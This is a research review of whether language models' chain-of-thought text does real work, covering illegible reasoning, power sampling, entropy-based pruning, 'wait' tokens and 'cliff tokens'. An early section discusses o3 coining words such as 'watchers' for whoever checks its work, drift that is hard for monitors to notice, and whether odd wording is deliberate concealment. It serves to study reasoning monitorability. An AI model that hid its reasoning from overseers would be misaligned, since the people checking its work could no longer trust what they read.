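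Some odd words clearly acquire a use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined o3 at several points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In tests of its honesty, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on. Later it wrote them more often, and increasingly used them to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking its work from outside the scenario. GPT-5 uses "Redwood", the name of a research group, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing.

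Each of these terms looks like a normal English word, so the researchers found them only through extensive reading. The terms are better evidence of drift in meaning than strings of repeated words, and harder for someone monitoring the model to notice. The study didn't remove them to see whether the model's behavior depended on them.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) cut the illegible parts out of the models' reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report that this lowered performance considerably, and they take this to mean that the models could use text that people can't read.

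That conclusion is uncertain, because at least the R1 texts in the study probably came from a badly configured copy of the model. When nostalgebraist reran the experiment with another hosting company, the illegible text disappeared. On the questions where R1's reasoning had originally been least legible, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with the first company and 48% with the second. Another researcher, who commented on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, had also struggled to reproduce the R1 result.

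The comparison between companies doesn't show what happens when the reasoning is removed, though. Jose replied that illegible reasoning may be worse than clear reasoning but still better than none, and nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun had not tested this. Jose had also sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall connection between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right.

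As with other edits to reasoning text, some of the loss after removal may have come from the unfamiliar gaps.

### Shorthand, accident or something else

1a3orn's six possible explanations for strange reasoning text make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Removing the words hurts a lot. Their frequencies follow the pattern of human languages, with a few very common words and many rare ones. |
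| A harmless by-product | Removing the words hurts little or not at all. |
| A way out of a rut | Removing them hurts somewhat. They come in long blocks, and less often when the model can use other software. |
| Deliberate concealment | They are more common where people are likely to check the reasoning. |
| Random drift | Penalizing them costs no performance. |
| Two learned habits in conflict | They appear on unusual questions and don't become much more common during training. |

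Reasoning text can be a useful shorthand. The Qwen model that learned to reason in invented symbols solved most of its problems that way. Sullivan and Koller also describe work from 2026 in which prompting alone got models to compress text into a form that models could read but people couldn't. However, shorthand is a poor explanation for o3's repetitions, which only make the text longer.

A technical report from Meta, quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's post, describes how training can reinforce gibberish as a by-product. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training. Later it could become more common again, especially on long programming tasks, after some solutions containing it had succeeded.

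Before publishing the paper, Jose favored a version of this explanation in which the words aren't part of the reasoning but the model has come to rely on them slightly, perhaps because they give it additional forward passes. He expected that removing them would lower performance a little. Sullivan and Koller describe the loss reported in the finished paper as "considerable", which fits his version less well.

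1a3orn compares the model to an athlete who wins in red socks and may keep wearing them without knowing whether they helped. A model's repeated words could begin the same way and later become useful, for instance by helping the model move away from a failed approach. The six explanations can therefore all be partly right, at different stages of training.

Two of these explanations look weaker than the rest. If o3 were hiding its thoughts, "marinade" should be more common in tests of its honesty than in science puzzles. It was slightly less common, at about 6,900 times its normal frequency in the honesty tests and 8,300 times in the puzzles. Purely random drift does not easily explain why R1 performed worse when DeepSeek rewarded it for consistent language. However, the loss was small, and bilingual people also mix Chinese with English.

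Answer-based rewards may not have caused the most extreme repetition in o3. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one of the researchers behind the metagaming study reported that strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer before o3's safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text. The observation rests on a small number of published examples, but it counts against the simple view that rewards cause drift and supervised fine-tuning prevents it. Words such as "watchers" had already taken on new meanings before safety training.

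The same researcher thinks that words will normally change their meaning when a developer rewards only answers, and that some models' reasoning is tidy because their developers put pressure on the wording. He points out that DeepSeek had to fine-tune R1 on readable examples after R1-Zero's text was hard to read. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 still shows signs of drift. About 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, and the foreign words often made sense in context.

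Nostalgebraist replied that o3 is the exception. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models all write much more readable reasoning, and some of them are more capable than o3. On this view, the readability of the reasoning depends largely on the text a model learned from before reinforcement learning began. Strange language would then result from how one company trained its model, not from rewarding answers in general. Nostalgebraist also objected that the opposing view becomes untestable if its supporters can attribute every readable model to hidden pressure on the wording.

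That objection is reasonable, but training does sometimes put hidden pressure on the reasoning text. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI mistakenly gave the reasoning text to the models that assigned rewards in some of its recent training. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Rewards in those runs may have depended partly on how the reasoning read, so we can't use the resulting models to learn what happens to the wording when only the answer is rewarded.

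## Whether a step's probability predicts its usefulness

Several methods for shortening reasoning delete its most predictable parts, which would be the natural ones to remove if most reasoning text were useless imitation. But useful computation can also be predictable, since a model that multiplies well assigns a high probability to "740" after "37 × 20 =". A step's probability is therefore informative only if predictable text turns out to matter less than other text.

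### Favoring likely solutions

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested what happens when a base model writes solutions that it already finds likely. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of every complete solution x to a power α and draws solutions in proportion to the result:

chance of drawing x = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

With α = 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method doesn't train the model or check its answers.

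Nobody can calculate the sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The choice between the two versions favors the more probable one, after correcting for how likely the model was to propose each. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. On mathematics problems, this method takes about nine times as many tokens as writing a solution once.

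The table compares power sampling with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. "Low temperature" is a simpler method that raises the probability of each next token to the same power. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and problems | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
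| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
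| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA-Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling produced over 85% of the gain that reinforcement learning gave the two Qwen models. Low temperature alone accounted for much of this gain.

The programming results are less reliable. Reinforcement learning made Phi worse at programming and hardly better at mathematics, so that training run is a poor comparison. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) also reports a very different HumanEval score for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling, 64.0%. Karan and Du's method raised it to 76.2%, a gain of 12 points instead of 29.

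Karan and Du also measured how probable the MATH-500 solutions were under the base model. Solutions written after reinforcement learning clustered at the highest probabilities, and power-sampled solutions had slightly lower ones. The more accurate methods therefore produced more predictable text. Their solutions were also longer, averaging 671 tokens after reinforcement learning and 679 with power sampling, compared with 600 with ordinary sampling.

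### The likeliest word and the likeliest solution

Low temperature and power sampling both favor probable text, but they can favor different solutions. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an invented model that has to work out 2 + 2. The model begins with PLAN 40% of the time and GUESS 60%. PLAN always leads to CALC, after which the model has a 95% chance of answering 4 and otherwise answers 5. After GUESS, it has only a 55% chance of answering 4.

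| Solution | Ordinary probability | With power sampling (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| PLAN, CALC, 4 | 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% | 55% |
| PLAN, CALC, 5 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% | about 0% |
| GUESS, 4 | 0.6 × 0.55 = 33% | 31% |
| GUESS, 5 | 0.6 × 0.45 = 27% | 14% |

GUESS is the most likely first word, but the most likely complete solution begins with PLAN. Low-temperature sampling chooses the first word using only that word's probability, so it raises the probability of GUESS from 60% to 83.5%. Power sampling raises the probability of PLAN from 40% to 55%. The share of correct answers is 71% with ordinary sampling, 74% with low temperature and 86% with power sampling.

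Ji and colleagues prove that the two methods differ by one factor for each token:

power-sampling weight of a token = (its probability)^α × ζ

Here ζ is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations after the token, each raised to the power α. It is large when the model is confident about what comes next. In the example, ζ is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.81 for PLAN and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.13 for GUESS. PLAN's larger ζ outweighs GUESS's higher initial probability.

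The formula doesn't refer to the right answer. If the model had a 90% probability of answering 5 after GUESS, power sampling would raise the share of wrong answers from 56% to 80%. The method works on real problems only to the extent that a model's confident solutions tend to be correct.

Favoring more probable solutions also helps only up to a point. Karan and Du got the best results with α = 4, and Ji and colleagues found that 8 was too high. With Qwen2.5-7B, choosing the most likely of 32 solutions scored 65.0% on MATH-500, while Ji and colleagues' faster version of power sampling scored 70.8%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a majority vote among 16 solutions scored 78.9%, better than either version of power sampling. Power sampling added only one point on MATH-500 for a DeepSeek model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, as one would expect if that training had already favored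 the likely solutions.

Models often solve more problems when they write text to which they assign higher probability, so high probability is not evidence that text is useless. But power sampling scores whole solutions, and a likely solution can still contain likely sentences that contribute nothing to reaching the answer.

In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at where uncertainty occurs in solutions. Wrong answers tended to have higher total entropy than correct ones. Uncertain positions were few and clustered, and 56.7% of the blocks in HumanEval solutions contained none. Their version of power sampling rewrites text only around uncertain positions. It reached 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about the same as full power sampling. Rewriting predictable stretches evidently helps little, but they remain in the text, so this doesn't show that the model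 could do without them.

### Deleting predictable text

In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) calculated the average entropy of each reasoning step, replaced the lowest-entropy 80% of steps with a marker, and had the model answer from what was left. Because the removed steps were short, this saved only about 27% to 45% of the tokens on competition problems.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy stayed at 88.2% on MATH-500 but fell from 63.3% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME problems. The 14-billion-parameter version lost about seven points, or two problems, on each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME sets. Qwen3-8B's accuracy hardly changed. In a separate comparison on 50 problems, removing random or high-entropy steps reduced accuracy much more.

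The paper also gives a theoretical reason for removing low-entropy steps. If S is a step and A the answer, then

information S gives about A, given all the other steps ≤ entropy of S, given the steps before it

A second theorem extends this to any set of steps. Both theorems are correct, but neither shows that a model can do without the steps. For a model that tracks the five cups perfectly, every row has an entropy of zero, so by this measure the rows together contain no information about the answer. Yet the small models of He and colleagues almost never solved the problem without the rows. The question already determined the final order, but the models couldn't find it in one pass, and this measure doesn't account for the computation needed to find it.

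*Pruning the Unsurprising* (2025) also treats predictable steps as dispensable, and removes those whose first token has low surprisal. *PEAR* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Removing the 20% to 40% of tokens with the highest entropy from Qwen3-4B's reasoning left accuracy unchanged or raised it.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared both approaches with random deletion on six newer models from the GPT-OSS, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families. Neither keeping low-entropy sentences nor keeping high-entropy ones was reliably better than keeping random ones. For GPT-OSS 20B on the 2025 AIME problems, both were worse than random selection. With at least half of the text removed, random selection preserved 78% to 90% of the original accuracy, compared with 60% to 89% for keeping high-entropy sentences and 40% to 79% for keeping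 low-entropy ones.

Keeping individual low-entropy tokens did help, but only in mathematics. The researchers attribute this to numbers, which are easy to predict because the context often leaves only ten digits to choose from. When they excluded numbers, the remaining low-entropy tokens did worse than random ones. On science questions, where numbers matter less, all the selections did about equally well.

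Numbers alone worked poorly as a prompt because a bare list of digits is hard to follow, so the researchers also restored the activations that the model had originally computed at the tokens they kept. With these activations, numbers making up 10% to 20% of the text recovered almost all of the accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems. Line breaks and the ends of sentences gave no such benefit.

The restored activations were computed from the full text, so they may contain more information than the written digits. Even so, the most useful tokens in this test were highly predictable, as in the "740" example, where a token is both likely text and a needed result.

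### Overpredicted "wait"

The word "wait" is a better example of predictable text that a model can do without. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 6,023 responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest R1-Distill model. Words such as "wait", "hmm", "however" and "maybe" appeared twice as often in wrong responses as in correct ones. In the 100 responses with the most uses of "wait", the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it occurred.

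They then penalized these words so that the model rarely wrote them. Accuracy on MATH-500 changed little at any difficulty level, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The share of failures that Ding and colleagues attribute to excessive reflection or running out of space fell from 86% to 37%.

Many of these words were therefore unnecessary for this model, but the probability of 0.88 is weak evidence for that. It was measured only where the model had written "wait", and models mostly write tokens to which they assign a high probability. The researchers also chose the responses in which "wait" appeared most often. A correct digit in a calculation would often have an even higher probability.

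Another of their experiments suggests how "wait" becomes so predictable. They inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, and the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. This may also explain why Wang and colleagues found "wait" among the highest-entropy tokens. The first "wait" could be a choice among several plausible tokens, and later ones could mostly follow from it.

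Wrong responses may contain more of these words because hard problems cause both hesitation and mistakes. Suppressing the words also doesn't necessarily stop the model from checking its work, because it can still recalculate a result without using them.

The suppression result comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Evidence from larger or newer models more strongly suggests that "wait" is useful. Boppana and colleagues found that R1 and GPT-OSS 120B changed course about twice as often when they were uncertain. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success rose from 16% to 80% around the words "But wait", as the model began to correct its arithmetic. Neither finding shows how suppressing the word would affect these models.

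### The chance of success along the way

The figures for Qwen3-4B come from measuring the potential of a solution as the model writes it. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines potential as the probability that the model will reach the right answer from a partial reasoning text. The researchers estimate it by having the model finish the text 128 times.

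They applied this to correct solutions of AIME problems that each model solved only some of the time. Between 36% and 62% of the solutions, depending on the model, contained a sharp rise in potential. In one geometry problem, Qwen2.5-7B's potential fell when the model tried an inequality that didn't help. It rose when the model stated that two sides of a box had to be equal, and again when the model found the root of an equation. The last rise came from simple arithmetic that this model often got wrong.

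Only 15% to 45% of the correct solutions made progress without a substantial setback. Bachmann and colleagues write that sharp drops are more common in reasoning models, but their figures are mixed. These drops appeared in 40% of solutions by Llama-3.1-70B, a non-reasoning model, and in 18% of those by Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model.

In some solutions, the potential stayed near zero until the end, then jumped. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long argument about one problem, then gave the correct answer, 80, which didn't follow from the argument. The paper treats such late jumps as lucky guesses. They occurred in 20% of correct solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B and in none by Qwen3-32B. The text before such a guess is a good candidate for pure imitation, because it looked like a derivation but didn't make a correct answer more likely.

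A step can be useful even when the potential stays flat, for the same reason that resampling can miss a needed result such as 740. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that a model always gets right but still has to write out.

Qwen3-0.6B also became considerably more accurate on AIME problems when given the first 20% of a reasoning text by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. The opening part of reasoning by GPT-OSS 20B, a stronger model from another developer, helped too, but less. This counts against the idea that useful reasoning text is mostly a code that only the model that wrote it can use.

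### Cliff tokens

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, measured the same probability after every single token. They call a token a cliff if the chance of success falls by more than a threshold when the model writes it:

drop > 0.1 + 1.645 × standard error

Each estimated chance of success comes from only 64 completions of the text, so the threshold depends on the standard error to allow for noise. In the Qwen3-4B solution, one token lowered the estimate from 69% to 34%. The standard error is about 8 points, which makes the threshold about 24 points, so the 35-point drop qualifies.

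In another example, Llama-3.1-8B had to factor 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. Once it had written a second 7 in place of the 3, it usually failed.

Ko and colleagues found 709 cliff tokens in 1,610 solutions by seven models. For each wrong solution that contained one, they returned to the first cliff token and had the model continue with or without that token. On a set of school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 23% of the time with the token and 60% without it. Of all the solutions that contained a cliff token, 32% still ended in a correct answer.

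Cliff tokens were less probable than other tokens. The table shows the percentage of cliff tokens that were the model's top choice and the percentage that the model gave a probability above 99%.

| Model | Cliff tokens, top choice | All tokens, top choice | Cliff tokens, nearly certain | All tokens, nearly certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3 | 96.9 | 47.9 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.6 | 97.5 | 44.4 | 73.9 |
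| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.8 | 96.5 | 29.8 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 95.2 | 22.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.1 | 96.0 | 16.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.8 | 96.4 | 9.0 | 74.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.0 | 97.3 | 45.2 | 77.6 |

Ko and colleagues interpret the nearly certain cliffs as failures that the model is strongly disposed to make. These cliffs are much more likely to be measurement noise. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a token has a probability of 99% and the model succeeds 34% of the time after it. Even if every other token led to the right answer, the chance of success before it would be

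0.99 × 34% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 34.7%

The drop is less than one point. In general, a token with probability p can't lower the chance of success by more than 1 − p. A drop must be at least 18 points to count as a cliff, so a real cliff can occur only at a token with a probability of 82% or less.

Each solution has hundreds of tokens, so some estimates will fall this far by chance. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Raising the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 removed 73 of Gemma's 84 cliffs. Training Llama-3.1-8B to avoid the nearly certain cliffs left its accuracy on GSM8K at about 82%, while training it to avoid top choices it was less sure of raised accuracy to 84.6%.

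The cliffs at unlikely tokens look real. At 17 of Qwen3-8B's cliffs, the sampled token was not the model's top choice, and substituting the top choice raised the chance of success at 15 of them. Excluding the probable false alarms would make the remaining cliff tokens look even less likely compared with ordinary text.

A token or step that the model was 99% certain to write also can't raise the potential by more than one percentage point. Predictable steps therefore always seem unimportant when researchers compare the chance of success before and after them, even if the answer depends on what they contain.

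### A test that combines the measurements

A better test of whether likely text is idle would have four parts:

1. Choose problems that the model solves when it writes out its reasoning but almost never solves with filler or an immediate answer, so that the text as a whole must matter.
2. Measure the surprisal of each step under the base model, not the trained one.
3. Go back to the point before each step, have the model write other continuations of similar length, and compare the answers, as in the resampling studies.
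4. Keep only continuations in which the step's content never reappears, as Macar and colleagues did with their blackmail scenario.

The fourth part is essential because sampled continuations rarely omit predictable steps. If a model is 99% certain to write a result, only about one continuation in 100 will leave it out at that point, and many of those will state it later. To study reasoning without the result, researchers would need a great many samples or would have to prevent the model from writing it.

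Suppose a model solves 90% of cup problems with written steps and 2% without. One solution contains a plan, "I'll track the whole row, not each cup", with a surprisal of 30 bits. It also contains the row after the third swap, "green, white, yellow, red, blue", with a surprisal of 0.015 bits, which is a probability of 99%. The third step is "Wait, let me check that swap again", at 0.5 bits. The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points accuracy would fall if each step's content stayed out of the text:

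| Account | Plan (30 bits) | Row of cups (0.015 bits) | "Wait" (0.5 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong imitation | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak imitation, State over Tokens, content as computation | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| Prompt augmentation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra computation alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the strong form of the imitation hypothesis is right, likely text doesn't help, so the whole benefit of writing must come from a few unlikely steps, such as the plan. The accounts in the second row predict a large loss for the row of cups, because without it the model would have to do two swaps at once. They predict little loss for the plan, because tracking each cup separately also works. The last two accounts predict little or no loss for any step, because under both, other text could replace it.

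This test can't distinguish between the three accounts in the second row. To do that, researchers would also have to reword the row of cups so that it keeps its meaning but becomes unlikely text, because the three accounts predict different results for that change.

Three studies each cover only some of this design's four parts. Ko and colleagues combined probability with resampling, but their models could write the same content again later. Macar and colleagues controlled for repeated content but did not measure how predictable it was. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) scores a step by how much an intervention changes the model's confidence in its answer, which measures usefulness but not probability.

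The deletion experiments on the six newer models come closest to testing the middle column. In mathematics, numbers were easy to predict, and when the researchers restored their activations, they were more useful than random tokens. If that also holds when a model has to work without those numbers from the start, the strong form's prediction of zero is wrong.
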